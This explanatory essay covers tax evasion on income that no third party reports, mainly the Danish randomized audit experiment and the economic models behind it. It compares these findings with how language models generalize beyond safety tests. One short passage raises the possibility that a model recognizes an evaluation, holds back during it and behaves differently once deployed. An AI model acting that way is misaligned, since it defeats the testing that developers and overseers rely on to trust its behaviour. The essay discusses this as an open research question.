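# Tax Evasion Where No Third Party Reports the Income, and What It Suggests About AI Safety Training

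## Third-party reporting, tax audits and the comparison with AI safety training

Third-party reporting means that an employer, bank or other payer tells the tax authority directly what it paid a taxpayer. All advanced economies rely on it heavily, and it strongly affects which income people declare. Take an office worker in Denmark who earns a salary and, a few times a year, a fee for giving a talk. The employer has already reported the salary to the tax authority, and the worker declares all of it. The fee may reach the tax return only if the worker enters it, and often the worker does not. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010; final version in *Econometrica*, 2011) describes a large randomized audit experiment that found this pattern. There was very little evasion on income that payers report, and a good deal on income that only the taxpayer reports.

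The pattern has also raised the question of whether language models behave safely in situations their developers have not tested. Developers train the models to behave safely and then test them, but they can test only some of the situations in which people will use the models.

### How a tax authority checks a return

In Denmark, most of the work of a tax return is done before the taxpayer sees it. The Danish Customs and Tax Administration's *Tax in Denmark* (2018), a guide for newcomers, explains that each November the authority forecasts a person's income and deductions for the coming year and uses them to calculate a tax rate. The employer receives this rate automatically, calculates the tax on each payslip and deducts it before paying the worker. Under this system, called withholding, workers never have to hand over the tax themselves because they never receive that part of their pay.

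Employers also report what they paid, banks report interest earned and owed, and unions and unemployment funds report membership fees. By the middle or end of March, the authority has compiled these figures into a tax assessment notice, in effect a tax return that is already filled in. Taxpayers check it, correct it and add what is missing. In 2026, according to the Danish Tax Agency's *Tax assessment notice (årsopgørelse)*, people could see the notice from 23 March and had until 20 May to change it. A Danish tax official told The Local (2024) that most taxpayers make few changes or none, and that most changes are claims for commuting costs and household services. To understate a salary, a worker would have to change a figure the authority already has.

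Danish tax law calls ordinary pay A-income, from which the employer withholds tax, and calls freelance earnings and one-off fees, such as the lecture fee, B-income, from which nobody withholds. According to the Danish Tax Agency's *B-income* page, B-income often doesn't appear automatically on the assessment notice of people who also have other personal income, so they must enter it themselves. The page also calculates the tax on a fee of 1,000 kroner for someone with a withholding rate of 38%. A labour market contribution of 8% takes 80 kroner, income tax takes 38% of the remaining 920, and the total rounds up to 430 kroner. The office worker saves this amount by not entering the fee, provided nobody notices.

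In the United States, taxpayers generally prepare their own returns, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) compares them with payers' reports afterwards. Payers send the IRS information returns, forms stating who received how much, and usually send the recipient a copy. McDermott (2023) explains in *The Federal Tax Gap*, a report for the research service of the US Congress, that computers can then routinely check the declared figures against the payers' figures without an official opening the file. The scale is hard to match by other means. In fiscal year 2024 the IRS (2025) received almost 4.6 billion information returns and closed 505,514 audits, or roughly 9,100 information returns for every audit.

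Reporting and withholding often go together, but they are separate. McDermott sorts American income by how visible it is to the IRS. Wages and salaries come with both reporting and withholding. Pensions, dividends and interest come with substantial reporting but no withholding, and capital gains and partnership income come with some reporting. Sole proprietors' profits, rents, royalties and farm income come with little or no reporting, so the IRS depends on what the taxpayer chooses to write down. This last kind is self-reported income. The boundary between self-reported and other income does not always follow the lines on the tax form. A waiter's wages and tips belong on the same line of an American return, but Kleven and colleagues point out that employers' reports often leave out the tips.

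In an audit, or examination, an official asks the taxpayer for records and uses them to verify or correct the return. Tax authorities select most of the returns they audit because something looks wrong, which is a sensible use of staff but a poor way to learn how honest people are in general. To learn that, an authority needs random audits, whose results can represent the whole population.

The chance of an audit also differs from the detection probability, which is the chance that the tax authority finds a given piece of evasion. An auditor may go through a plumber's books and miss the cash jobs, while a computer check may show that a return omits bank interest even if no auditor reads the return.

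### Evasion, avoidance and honest error

Tax evasion is deliberately and illegally failing to pay tax one owes. Tax avoidance is legally arranging one's affairs to owe less. In Denmark, someone who hires a cleaner partly because household services are deductible is avoiding tax. Danish commuters may also deduct travel to a workplace more than 12 km away, but not for days on which they worked from home. A commuter who claims the whole year because they forgot this has made an error, while one who remembered and claimed it anyway has evaded tax, though their returns look identical.

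The tax gap is the difference between the tax that people and businesses legally owe and the tax they pay on time. It excludes avoidance but includes both evasion and error, and McDermott reports that the share due to each is unclear. Third-party reporting should reduce both, because it makes lying about a figure riskier and reminds forgetful people what the figure is. Some of the difference in accuracy between reported wages and reported lecture fees must come from this reminder.

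Here, the evasion rate is the share of a given kind of income that taxpayers illegally leave off their returns. The rate depends on which income is counted. A taxpayer with a salary of 400,000 kroner who hides their only fee, of 4,000, has an evasion rate of about 1% on total income and 100% on fees.

### Why most people pay

Few people are audited. McDermott puts the American audit rate for individual returns at 0.9% for tax year 2010 and 0.3% for 2019. The rate is higher for the rich. For tax year 2021, according to the IRS's *Compliance presence*, it was 6.6% for people reporting incomes of $10 million or more, though only 0.9% for those between $1 million and $5 million. The numbers have since changed again with staffing and priorities. Taxgirl (2026), a tax news site, citing the Treasury's inspector general, reports that the IRS began about 307,000 examinations of individuals in fiscal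 2025, down from about 387,000 the year before. The IRS processed almost 162.8 million individual returns in fiscal 2025, so it began fewer than two examinations for every thousand returns.

On these odds, cheating looks profitable. Suppose, in round numbers, that a taxpayer hides income on which the tax is $100, that the chance of an audit is 1%, that an audit always finds the hidden income, and that the penalty equals the unpaid tax. The taxpayer pays $200 in tax and penalty if audited and nothing otherwise. Hiding the income therefore costs $2 on average, compared with $100 for reporting it, so a person who cared only about money would hide everything.

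Yet taxpayers pay most of what they owe on time. McDermott puts the American tax gap for 2014 to 2016 at an average of $496 billion a year, or only 15% of what taxpayers owed. About four-fifths of it came from returns that understated the tax due, and the rest from people who filed correctly but paid late or too little, or who never filed. Late payments and enforcement later brought the gap down to 13%. The standard economic model of evasion predicted far more cheating than anyone observed, and economists who reviewed the research in the 1990s regarded this as the model's biggest failure.

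One response is that people are unwilling to cheat and pay out of honesty, duty, guilt, patriotism or a sense that others are paying too, motives economists call tax morale. The Danish guide for newcomers appeals to tax morale when it describes an "unwritten social contract" under which people with jobs support children, pensioners and the sick. It says most Danes think the system benefits them even when they find their own bill too high.

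The other response is that people cannot cheat, or at least cannot get away with it. According to the next page of the same Danish guide, the authority automatically receives most of the information it needs about most individuals. Kleven and colleagues, who credit the point to the economist Joel Slemrod, argue that the audit rate is a poor measure of a wage earner's risk of being caught. If an employer has reported the income, evasion is almost certain to be detected with or without an audit, so the 1% in the example above is the wrong number to use.

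Both explanations can be partly true, but they predict different behavior from the office worker with the lecture fees. A worker who pays out of duty would declare both the salary and the fees, while one who pays because the authority already knows about the income would declare the salary but might leave out the fees. The second explanation also implies that evasion may shift from a newly checked item to an unchecked one, which is called displacement. For example, if lecture organizers had to report the fees they pay, a worker determined to save tax might start inflating a deduction that nobody checks. Where displacement happens, more reporting brings in less money than the newly declared income would suggest.

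Third-party reporting works only if the payer reports. In undeclared work, which the Danish guide calls moonlighting, neither the employer nor the worker reports the income, so the tax authority has no figure to compare with the return.

### Safety training and evaluation of language models

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, much of which contains things no developer would want the model to repeat or act on. Developers therefore train the model further. In a common procedure, the model answers many prompts, people or other models score the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Safety training is the part of this further training meant to prevent harmful or unauthorized behaviour. A developer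 might use it to train a model to refuse to help with a poisoning, or to leave alone files that a user told it not to touch.

Developers and outside testers then evaluate the result. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the methods, describes three kinds of evaluation. The first measures capabilities, the most testers can get a model to do. The second measures propensities, what the model tends to do by default, and the third checks whether safeguards would hold if the model tried to get round them. Propensity matters most for the comparison with taxpayers. Testers may use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with standard scoring, or they may try to provoke bad behaviour by any means they can think of, which is called red teaming.

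No such programme can cover every situation, because the number of possible situations multiplies with each feature that varies. Evaluation coverage is the range of situations in which developers test or score a model's behaviour, during training or before release. Suppose that testers vary ten features, such as the language, the length of the conversation, the tools available to the model and the apparent purpose of the user, and allow only five settings for each. That gives 9,765,625 combinations. Grey and Segerie note that even seemingly trivial changes in the format of a prompt can alter a model's performance. They also stress that tests can show that a model is capable of something dangerous, but not that it is incapable of it.

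Developers rely on generalization, the carrying over of trained behaviour to situations that were not in training. A language model would be useless without some of it, since few prompts exactly match one from training. Only experiments can settle how far safe behaviour in particular carries over. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, makes those experiments harder to interpret. Grey and Segerie raise the possibility that a model might detect an evaluation and hold back during it, then behave differently in ordinary use. More tests of the same recognizable kind would then not help much.

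Danish wage earners are honest about income that someone else reports, but much less so about income that nobody else reports. A language model might likewise behave well in the situations that training and testing reach, and less well elsewhere. But taxpayers know the rules and have something to gain by breaking them, and it is far from obvious that either is true of a trained model, so whether the parallel holds has to be settled by evidence about models.

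Some people who work on AI believe that current models are aligned by default, meaning that ordinary training, without any special breakthrough, already produces systems that behave as their developers intend. Good behaviour in tests is a large part of the case for this belief. How strongly it supports the belief depends on how well the tested situations represent the untested ones. The tax figures show the risk of assuming that they represent them well, because an inspector who examined only wages would conclude that Danes hardly ever evade tax.

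## An economic model of evasion when some income is reported by others

The standard economic model of tax evasion treats cheating as a gamble. In *Income tax evasion*, Allingham and Sandmo (1972) described a taxpayer who knows their own income, which the tax authority does not. The taxpayer decides how much to declare by weighing the tax saved against the risk of detection and a penalty. They built the model, which badly overestimated cheating, mainly to find out whether higher tax rates lead people to cheat more.

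### A fixed chance of detection

Suppose the office worker with the lecture fees earns 100 in total and pays tax at 40%, so that declaring everything leaves 60. The penalty is half of the evaded tax, and the authority has a 2% chance of finding whatever the worker hides. If the worker hides the whole 100 and the authority misses it, the worker keeps 100. If the authority finds it, the worker pays the tax of 40 plus a penalty of 20, and keeps 40. On average, hiding everything leaves the worker with 38.8 more than declaring it.

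Each krone of evaded tax brings an average gain of 1 − p(1 + θ) kroner, where p is the detection probability and θ is the penalty as a share of the evaded tax. *Why Do People Pay Taxes?* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2007) puts realistic values of p between 1% and 3%, and of θ between 0.5 and 2, so the average return on evasion is between 91% and 98.5%. US penalties in the 1990s were usually lower. *Tax Compliance* (Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein, 1998) reports that the usual civil penalty was 20% of the underpaid tax, or 75% for fraud, and that only 4.1% of the taxpayers whose returns the IRS reassessed after an audit in fiscal year 1995 received any penalty.

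Allingham and Sandmo allowed for most people's dislike of risk, but this only limits how much a taxpayer hides. Andreoni and colleagues point out that if the gamble pays on average, even a very cautious person would hide some small amount, so everyone in the model cheats at least a little. Dhami and al-Nowaihi put the actual share of taxpayers who evade at about 30%, after allowing for honest mistakes.

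The model also predicts too much evasion. Economists measure dislike of risk with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, and realistic values lie between 1 and 5. Offered an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000, someone with a coefficient of 1 would accept about 70,700 for certain instead, and someone with a coefficient of 5 would accept about 58,600. In the example above, a taxpayer anywhere in this range hides the entire 100. For the taxpayer to hide only 10, the coefficient must be about 47. Dhami and al-Nowaihi cite an earlier calculation that needed a coefficient of 70 to match actual evasion. Someone with that coefficient would accept about 50,500 in place of the same even chance, only about 500 more than the worst outcome.

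### A chance of detection that rises with the amount hidden

Kleven and colleagues also treat evasion as a gamble, but in their model the chance of detection depends on how much the taxpayer hides instead of being fixed. They also assume that the taxpayer cares only about the average result, not the risk. This makes honesty harder to explain, because such a person is more willing to gamble than someone who dislikes risk.

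Let e be the income hidden, t the tax rate and p(e) the chance that the authority finds it. Compared with declaring everything, the expected gain from hiding e is

G(e) = te − p(e)(1 + θ)te

The term te is the tax saved. The term after the minus sign is what the taxpayer expects to hand back, namely the evaded tax plus the penalty, multiplied by the chance of having to pay them. To find the best amount to hide, take the derivative with respect to e and set it equal to zero. The tax rate t multiplies everything and cancels, leaving

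(1 + θ)[p(e) + e·p′(e)] = 1

where p′(e) is the rate at which the chance of detection rises as the taxpayer hides more. Economists often express such a rate as an elasticity. Here the elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which p rises when e rises by 1%, so ε = e·p′(e)/p(e). Substituting it in gives

p(1 + θ)(1 + ε) = 1

The right-hand side is the one krone of tax saved by hiding slightly more income, and the left-hand side is the expected cost of saving it. The taxpayer gains by hiding more while the left-hand side is below 1, and has hidden too much once it is above 1. The factor p is the chance that the taxpayer has to repay the extra krone, and 1 + θ is the amount they then pay, which is the krone plus the penalty. The factor 1 + ε is included because hiding more also makes the authority more likely to find everything the taxpayer had already hidden.

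In the original model with a fixed chance of detection, ε is zero. With p at 2% and θ at 0.5, the left-hand side is then 0.03, far below 1, and the taxpayer hides everything. For the same taxpayer to stop hiding more income at a 2% chance of detection, ε would have to be about 32, meaning that hiding 1% more raised the chance of detection by about 32%. That would be a strange assumption about audits alone. Larger evasion does attract more suspicion, and Kleven and colleagues note that professional tax preparers adjust how aggressive a return is to the audit risk the client will accept. But this suspicion should grow fairly gradually.

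Third-party reporting can make the chance of detection rise that steeply. A taxpayer who wants to hide income will start with whatever is hardest to find, such as the lecture fees. As long as e is smaller than the total fees, the authority has no figure to compare with the return, and p stays low. Once e exceeds the fees, the taxpayer must be understating the salary too, and a computer can find the mismatch without an audit. So p(e) is S-shaped. It is low and nearly flat at first, climbs steeply as e passes the total self-reported income, and then flattens close to 1.

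Where the curve is steep, ε is very large, so the condition holds near the point where the steep rise begins. The taxpayer therefore hides much of the self-reported income and none of the salary. If the curve starts to rise earlier, perhaps because some fees arrive by bank transfer and leave a trace, the taxpayer hides less and declares some of the fees.

### The example with a reported salary

Now suppose that 90 of the worker's 100 is salary, which the employer reports, and 10 is lecture fees, which nobody else reports. The chance of detection is 2% if the worker hides up to 10, and 98% if the worker hides more. If the authority detects any hidden income, it finds all of it. The tax rate is still 40%. The table shows the worker's expected gain compared with declaring everything.

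| Income hidden | Tax saved | Gain if nobody reports the salary, 50% penalty | Gain if the employer reports it, 50% penalty | Gain if the employer reports it, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 3.88 | 3.88 | 3.92 |
| 11 | 4.4 | 4.27 | −2.07 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 40.0 | 38.80 | −18.80 | 0.80 |

When the employer reports the salary, the worker does best by hiding exactly 10, for an expected gain of 4 − 0.02 × 1.5 × 4 = 3.88. Hiding 11 would save 4.4 in tax but bring a 98% chance of paying back one and a half times that amount, so the expected gain would be 4.4 − 0.98 × 1.5 × 4.4 = −2.07. The worker therefore hides all of the fees and declares the whole salary.

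Removing the penalty hardly changes the worker's choice. Hiding 10 now brings 3.92 and hiding 11 brings 0.09, so the worker still declares the whole salary. The worker does this almost entirely because the employer reports it.

The result without a penalty depends on the assumption that detection uncovers everything. The worker declares the salary because hiding one unit of it would lead the authority to the fees as well. Suppose instead that a computer corrects the salary figure and nobody looks any further. Hiding one unit of salary would then bring an expected gain of 0.008 without a penalty and an expected loss of about 0.19 with the 50% penalty. So where authorities check each item separately, reporting removes almost all the profit from hiding a salary, and a small penalty turns what is left into a loss.

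The example also predicts too much evasion of fees. It implies that nobody would declare any of them, but real people declare a good deal. Andreoni and colleagues thought that information reporting explained only part of American taxpayers' honesty. For tax year 1992, payers reported about three-quarters of the income that belonged on American returns, yet taxpayers declared 91.7% of the total. Even if all the undeclared income came from the quarter that payers did not report, taxpayers declared about two-thirds of that quarter.

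Tax morale could account for this, and so could traces that make self-reported income easier to find than the example assumes. Prospect theory is another possible explanation. It holds that people making decisions under risk feel losses more keenly than equal gains and treat small probabilities as larger than they are. Dhami and al-Nowaihi applied it to tax evasion, taking most of the parameters from experiments on unrelated decisions and allowing for the shame of exposure. Their model predicted realistic amounts of evasion, where the standard model predicted far too much. But a worker who exaggerates a 2% risk should be cautious about hiding any kind of income. The risks themselves must still differ to explain why the same worker declares the salary and hides the fees, so prospect theory works better as an addition to the reporting model than as a replacement.

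### Why the payer reports truthfully

So far we have assumed that the employer reports truthfully. But the worker and the employer could agree to report a salary of 45 instead of 90 and share the 18 saved in tax. If they can trust each other completely, third-party reporting does nothing to prevent evasion.

One obstacle to understating wages is that it raises the firm's reported profit, because wages are a deductible cost. If profits and wages are taxed at the same rate, the extra tax on profits cancels the tax saved on wages. This removes the gain only if the tax authority can see the firm's sales and purchases. A firm that can hide sales or invent purchases can understate its profits as well as its wages.

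*Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) argues that such agreements fail in large firms because too many people know about them. A large firm needs accurate records to plan production, pay its staff and borrow money. It might keep false books for the tax authority, but it has to use the true ones every day, and many employees see them. Any of these employees could reveal them out of anger at a manager, from conscience or by mistake.

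Let q be the chance that a given employee reveals the fraud, and N the number of employees who know about it. If the employees act independently, the chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With q at 1%, this is about 5% when five employees know and about 63% when a hundred do. Collusion stops paying when the chance of exposure reaches 1/(1 + θ), the same break-even point as for a single taxpayer facing a fixed risk. With a penalty of half the evaded tax, the break-even point is two-thirds, which is reached when 110 employees know if q is 1%, or about 1,100 if q is 0.1%.

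The penalty matters more here than it did for the worker. If θ is zero, the break-even chance is 1, and no firm is large enough to make collusion unprofitable, because colluders who are caught pay only what they already owed. An authority could be lenient with taxpayers who omit income that others have reported, but it needs some penalty for collusion to make those reports trustworthy.

Rewards for informers make collusion harder to sustain. Suppose an informer receives a share δ of everything the authority recovers. An employee will keep quiet only if their own part of the hidden income is at least δ of the total. If δ is 15%, at most six people can each have that much, so in a conspiracy of seven at least one person would gain by informing. The American reward programme that Kleven and colleagues describe pays 15% to 30%, though only in cases worth more than $2 million. Their calculation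 leaves out the harm to the informer, who may lose their job and friends. They accept that including it would raise the number of insiders needed to make collusion fail. People who have already lost their jobs have less to lose, and Japan makes use of this by letting laid-off workers claim unemployment benefits even if their employer never paid the contributions. The claims then lead the authority to the employer.

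The argument is weaker where few people know about the evasion. If each employee can see only their own pay, a firm can still cheat on behalf of a handful of its best-paid staff, although their share of the wage bill shrinks as the firm grows. Kleven and colleagues think much of the tax evasion by large companies is similar, because it hides profits in illegal tax shelters that only a few accountants understand. Very small firms may not need written records. In parts of Eastern Europe, small businesses commonly pay some wages in envelopes of cash and report only the rest. Large firms can also buy services such as cleaning from small suppliers, which can charge less because they evade tax. In random audits of Danish firms, detected evasion fell steeply as the number of employees rose, which fits the general pattern.

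### What the model predicts

The model makes several predictions that audits can test, and the Danish experiment tested most of those about individuals.

- The same person will declare income that payers report and hide much of the income that they don't. How much a taxpayer hides should therefore depend heavily on how much self-reported income they have.
- An audit, or a letter threatening one, will lead people to declare more self-reported income the following year, and a letter that threatens a certain audit will have more effect than one that threatens an even chance.
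- Neither audits nor letters will change what people declare of their reported income. The chance of detection there is already close to 1, so an audit can add almost nothing to it.
- If payers begin to report a new kind of income, the steep part of the curve moves, and evasion of that income should collapse. If 6 of the worker's 10 in fees came under reporting, the worker would hide only the other 4.
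- Collusion between payer and taxpayer will be more common in small firms and where people deal in cash.
- The tax rate will not affect evasion, because it cancelled out of the condition above. This prediction is less secure than the others. If taxpayers dislike risk, as most do, the standard model can imply that higher tax rates reduce evasion, and Dhami and al-Nowaihi report that most studies have found the opposite.

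No one of these results would rule out tax morale by itself, since people who declare their whole salary and do not react to a threatened audit might just be honest. But honest people would not react on self-reported income, such as lecture fees, either. Honesty alone is therefore a poor explanation if the same taxpayers respond to audits on that income but not on their salaries.

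## The Danish randomized audit experiment

In 2007 the Danish tax authority audited a large random sample of people without warning them, and did not audit another random sample. In 2008 it wrote to some people in both groups to say that it would, or might, audit their next return. Kleven and colleagues used the results to test whether people hide the income that only they report and declare the rest. They revised many of their figures slightly between the 2010 working paper and the final 2011 version.

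### How the authority ran the audits

The authority randomly selected 25,020 employees and 17,764 self-employed people. "Employees" meant everyone without a business, including pensioners and the unemployed. The authority deliberately oversampled self-employed people and employees with complicated returns. The self-employed made up about 42% of the sample, though only 7.6% of Danish taxpayers have income from self-employment. Kleven and colleagues weight the results to correct for the oversampling when they describe evasion among Danes in general.

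Half of the sample went into the audit group. Auditors checked every item on the returns that these people filed in 2007 for income earned in 2006. Nobody knew about the audit when filing, so the returns show what people declare in an ordinary year. To keep standards the same across its 30 regional centres, the tax authority ran workshops and gave each auditor a detailed manual. The project took up 21% of the authority's audit resources for the year.

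In an ordinary year, a computer flags returns that look wrong and officials choose which of them to audit. They audit about 4.2% of individual taxpayers. In the other half of the sample, the authority audited nobody, even if the computer had flagged the return. What this half declared the following year shows what the audited group would probably have declared without an audit.

Auditors could not audit a few taxpayers because they had died, left the country or become unreachable for some other reason. They audited 98.7% of the employees in the audit group and 92% of the self-employed. Kleven and colleagues kept the unaudited people in their calculations. Dropping them from only one half of the sample could have made the two halves differ, since these people may not be typical taxpayers.

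### Separating the two kinds of evasion

An audit shows how much income is missing from a return, but not whether a payer had already reported it. For each item, Kleven and colleagues therefore compared the payer's report, the original return, and the return after the audit. If a taxpayer declared less than the payer had reported and the auditor raised the figure, the researchers counted the increase, up to the payer's figure, as evasion of third-party-reported income. They counted any increase above that as evasion of self-reported income.

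Take a waiter whose restaurant reports wages of 300,000 kroner and knows nothing about the tips.

| Employer's report | Filed by the waiter | After the audit | Evasion of third-party-reported income | Evasion of self-reported income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 300,000 | 304,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 300,000 | 290,000 | 304,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| 300,000 | 290,000 | 296,000 | 6,000 | 0 |

In the last row the auditor decided that the employer had reported too much, so the waiter had hidden only 6,000.

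This rule does not work for deductions. Suppose a union reports a membership fee of 4,000 kroner, the member deducts 6,000, and the auditor disallows the extra 2,000. The member may have exaggerated the fee or added some other expense that nobody reports. Kleven and colleagues could not tell which, so they counted all such cases as evasion of self-reported income. This probably overstates that evasion slightly. In the working paper, deductions and other negative items accounted for only 536 of the 3,719 kroner of self-reported evasion that auditors found per taxpayer. Counting all 536 kroner as evasion of third-party-reported income instead would still leave the evasion rate on that income well below 1%.

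### What the auditors found

In the final version, auditors detected evasion equal to 2.2% of net income (income after deductions), nearly all of it on self-reported items.

| Detected evasion as a share of | 2010 working paper | 2011 final version |
|---|---|---|
| All net income | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Positive third-party-reported income | 0.2% | 0.23% |
| Positive self-reported income | 15.8% | 17.1% |
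| Self-reported net income | 36.9% | 41.6% |

"Positive" income means wages, profits, dividends and the like, before subtracting deductions or losses. On this measure, the final evasion rate was more than 70 times higher for self-reported income than for income that payers reported.

The 41.6% rate exaggerates how much people hide because it divides evasion by income net of deductions and losses. In the working paper, the average taxpayer declared 20,102 kroner of positive self-reported income and claimed 10,033 kroner of self-reported deductions and losses, which left a net 10,069. Auditors found 3,719 kroner of evasion, or 37% of that net amount. Deductions and losses cancelled half of the income without halving the amount that people could hide. Someone who declares fees of 20,000, deducts expenses of 19,000 and hides another 1,000 has an evasion rate of 100% on net self-reported income,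 but only 5% on the fees they declared.

The working paper's abstract gives the evasion rates as 0.3% and 37%, both as shares of net income. The 0.3% is the 536 kroner of third-party-reported income that people hid, divided by a net 195,969 kroner.

The working paper also reports undeclared income as a share of what people declared, not what they earned. For every 100 kroner of positive self-reported income on the returns, auditors found about 16 more, which is just under 14% of the total that should have been declared.

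Denmark's overall evasion rate was low because so little income was self-reported. In the working paper, self-reported income made up about 5% of net income but 87% of detected evasion. The share of income that is self-reported also explains much of the difference between occupations. Evasion on self-reported income was higher for shares (14.9%) than for self-employment (11.6%). Evasion as a share of all income of each type was lower for shares (4.9%) than for self-employment (8.1%), because third parties reported 67% of share income and only 11% of self-employment income.

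Withholding might also explain the low evasion rate on third-party-reported income, so Kleven and colleagues compared such income with and without withholding. The evasion rate was 0.18% with withholding and 2.1% without. Because both rates are far below the 15.8% for positive self-reported income, they concluded that third-party reporting is the main reason evasion is low. Withholding may still contribute, since 2.1% is almost twelve times 0.18%.

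These rates count only what auditors could detect, so they are lower bounds. Auditors probably missed more evasion on self-reported income than on income reported by third parties, because self-reported income often leaves no document to prove the taxpayer wrong. If so, the true gap between the rates for the two kinds of income is wider than the measured one.

### Different kinds of income in the same hands

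The tax authority randomly chose whom to audit, but it could not randomize what kind of income people earned. People who want to cheat might prefer to run a business, where cheating is easier, while more honest people take salaried jobs. The difference in evasion between wages and profits would then be partly due to differences between the people who earn them.

One way to check is to look at self-employed people whose clients report some of their earnings. A firm that hires an independent contractor may tell the tax authority what it paid. Kleven and colleagues found that self-employed people evaded only 0.33% of the business income that others reported, though the working paper put the rate at 0.9%. The exact rate is not very reliable because little money was involved. Averaged over all Danish taxpayers, this income came to 1,164 kroner each, of which auditors found about 10 kroner undeclared.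 But even 0.9% is a small fraction of the 11.6% that the working paper found for business income nobody else reported.

The authority never withholds tax on self-employment income, so withholding cannot explain this result, and neither can a greater tendency to cheat among the self-employed. A weaker objection is that the clients who file reports are probably more formal businesses than the households that pay a plumber in cash, and their payments may be easier to trace even without the reports. Ruling this out would require a case where reporting was introduced for income that previously had none.

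Individual evaders also behaved much as the model predicts. Among people who evaded tax on self-reported income, the most common choice was to hide all of it, as the office worker did with the lecture fees.

Kleven and colleagues also measured how well different facts about a person predict whether an audit would lead to a correction. In the final version, facts about the return explained about 16% of the variation. These included whether the person had any self-reported income, how much they had, and whether the computer had flagged the return. Socio-economic facts, such as sex, marital status, home ownership and the size of the employer, explained about 2.5%. In the working paper, the shares were 17.1% and 2.1%, and both sets together explained only 17.4%.

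The working paper's estimates also give the chance of a correction for different kinds of taxpayer:

- about 1% for someone with no self-reported income on an unflagged return
- about 11% for someone with a small amount of it
- about 28% for someone with more than 20,000 kroner of it
- about 44% if the computer had flagged that last return as well

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the socio-economic facts, because the authority built the flags to find bad returns and an auditor has little to correct on a return that contains only a salary. Still, some apparent differences in honesty shrank or disappeared once the estimates accounted for what was on the return. Homeowners were about 6 percentage points more likely than other people to need a correction, but this difference disappeared among people with similar returns. Women were almost 6 points less likely than men to need one, and that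 difference fell to about 2 points. Church members were slightly less likely to need a correction, and a small difference remained. Kleven and colleagues accept that culture and psychology may play some part in evasion, but they think opportunity plays a much larger one.

### What people declared after an audit

The unaudited half of the sample served as a control group for measuring how an audit affects the next return. Earlier American studies had not found a significant effect, but their data were poor for this purpose. In some, taxpayers knew they had been selected for a special random study, which told them little about their usual risk of an audit. In others, the tax authority had chosen people because their returns looked suspicious, so they already differed from other taxpayers.

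Kleven and colleagues compared how declared income changed from one year to the next in the audited and unaudited halves. An audit raised the income people declared the following year by an average of 2,557 kroner, and 91% of the increase was in self-reported income. The effect on third-party-reported income was too small to distinguish from chance.

In the working paper, which has almost the same total, the increase in what people declared the following year equaled 45% of what the auditors had found in the first year. Self-employment income accounted for 1,804 kroner of the increase and share income for 633. These are averages for a sample in which self-employed people were heavily overrepresented, so auditing the average Dane would probably have a smaller effect.

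Most people in the audit group may not have known they were audited, because Danish auditors normally contact a taxpayer only if they think there is something to correct. Those they did contact had usually just learned that the tax authority could find what was missing from their returns. Kleven and colleagues argue that this raised these taxpayers' estimate of the risk of being caught hiding self-reported income.

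The audits may also have changed later reporting by teaching people tax law. A freelancer who loses a deduction in an audit may not have known the rule, and could stop claiming the deduction the following year without being any more afraid of getting caught. This too would change self-reported items and leave salaries alone. The audits alone cannot separate learning from fear, but the letters help, because the tax authority used them to warn people without correcting anything.

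### What people declared after a warning

In April 2008, about a month before the deadline for changing a return, the authority wrote to employees in both halves of the sample. It told a third of them that it would certainly audit their 2007 return, and another third that it would audit half the people in their group. The final third got no letter. The authority left out the self-employed because including them was impractical, so the letters did not reach the people with the most income to hide.

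In the letters, the authority told recipients that it had chosen them for "a special investigation" and would contact them if it found errors. It also reminded them that they could still change their return, even if they had already changed it once. The authority then carried out the audits it had announced, though less thoroughly than the year before.

By then, taxpayers had received returns that the authority had pre-filled with the payers' figures, so Kleven and colleagues measured how many people changed them. Among those who got no letter, 13.4% made a change that affected their net income. Among those who got either letter, the share was 1.65 percentage points higher, an increase of about 12%. Almost all the extra changes raised the person's reported income and therefore their tax.

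Most of the extra changes people made after receiving the letters raised their tax, which suggests that at least some of them knew what was missing from their returns. If the letters had only made people more careful, a good part of those changes should have lowered their tax, because honest people also forget to claim deductions. Changes that lowered tax did increase slightly among people whom the authority had not audited the year before, and some recipients complained about being selected, which a cheat would have had reason not to do.

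A letter announcing a certain audit had about twice the effect of one announcing a 50% chance of an audit, as the model predicts. The letters made a change about 18% more likely among people whom the authority had not audited before, but most of the effects among those it had audited were too small to distinguish from chance. The earlier audit may have already raised their estimate of the risk, or it may have already taught them the rules.

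These effects are small, given that only about one Danish taxpayer in 25 normally faces an audit each year. Even with an audit on the way, few additional people changed their return. Many recipients were employees with little self-reported income, so they had nothing to add. The letters raised the chance of an audit to 50% or 100%, but the chance of detecting something like a cash fee probably stayed much lower. Kleven and colleagues could not measure how much money the letters brought in, because incomes vary too much for such a small effect to show up.

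According to the final version, the earlier audits and the letters both changed self-reported income but had no effect on third-party-reported income. That change is hard to explain by honesty alone.

### The effect of tax rates

The model implies that tax rates do not affect evasion. Earlier American research had reached opposite conclusions about this, partly because tax rates rise with income, which makes their effects on evasion hard to separate.

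Danish tax law offered a better test. In 2006, the tax on an additional krone of income jumped from 47% to 62% once income passed 318,700 kroner. A self-employed person slightly above this threshold had a reason to bring their declared income down to it, either legally or by underreporting. Kleven and colleagues looked at self-employed people within 40,000 kroner of the threshold. If incomes had been spread evenly, fewer than 4% would have been within 1,500 kroner of it, but 19.1% were on the filed returns. This share fell to 14.2% after the audits, because auditors found unreported income that moved some people away from the threshold.

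The difference of about 5 percentage points is due to detected evasion. Kleven and colleagues converted it into an elasticity of about 0.06, which means that when the share of each extra krone that people keep falls by 1%, they hide additional income equal to about 0.06% of what they declare. At this threshold that share falls from 53% to 38%, a drop of 28%, so the extra evasion would be a little under 2% of declared income. The elasticity for all other responses, such as legally moving income into another year, was about 0.10.

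The tax on income from shares had a similar threshold, where the rate rose from 28% to 43%. An even larger proportion of taxpayers declared income almost exactly at this threshold, but the audits hardly changed this. Danish tax inspectors thought most of these taxpayers owned their own companies and had paid themselves dividends up to the threshold, which is legal.

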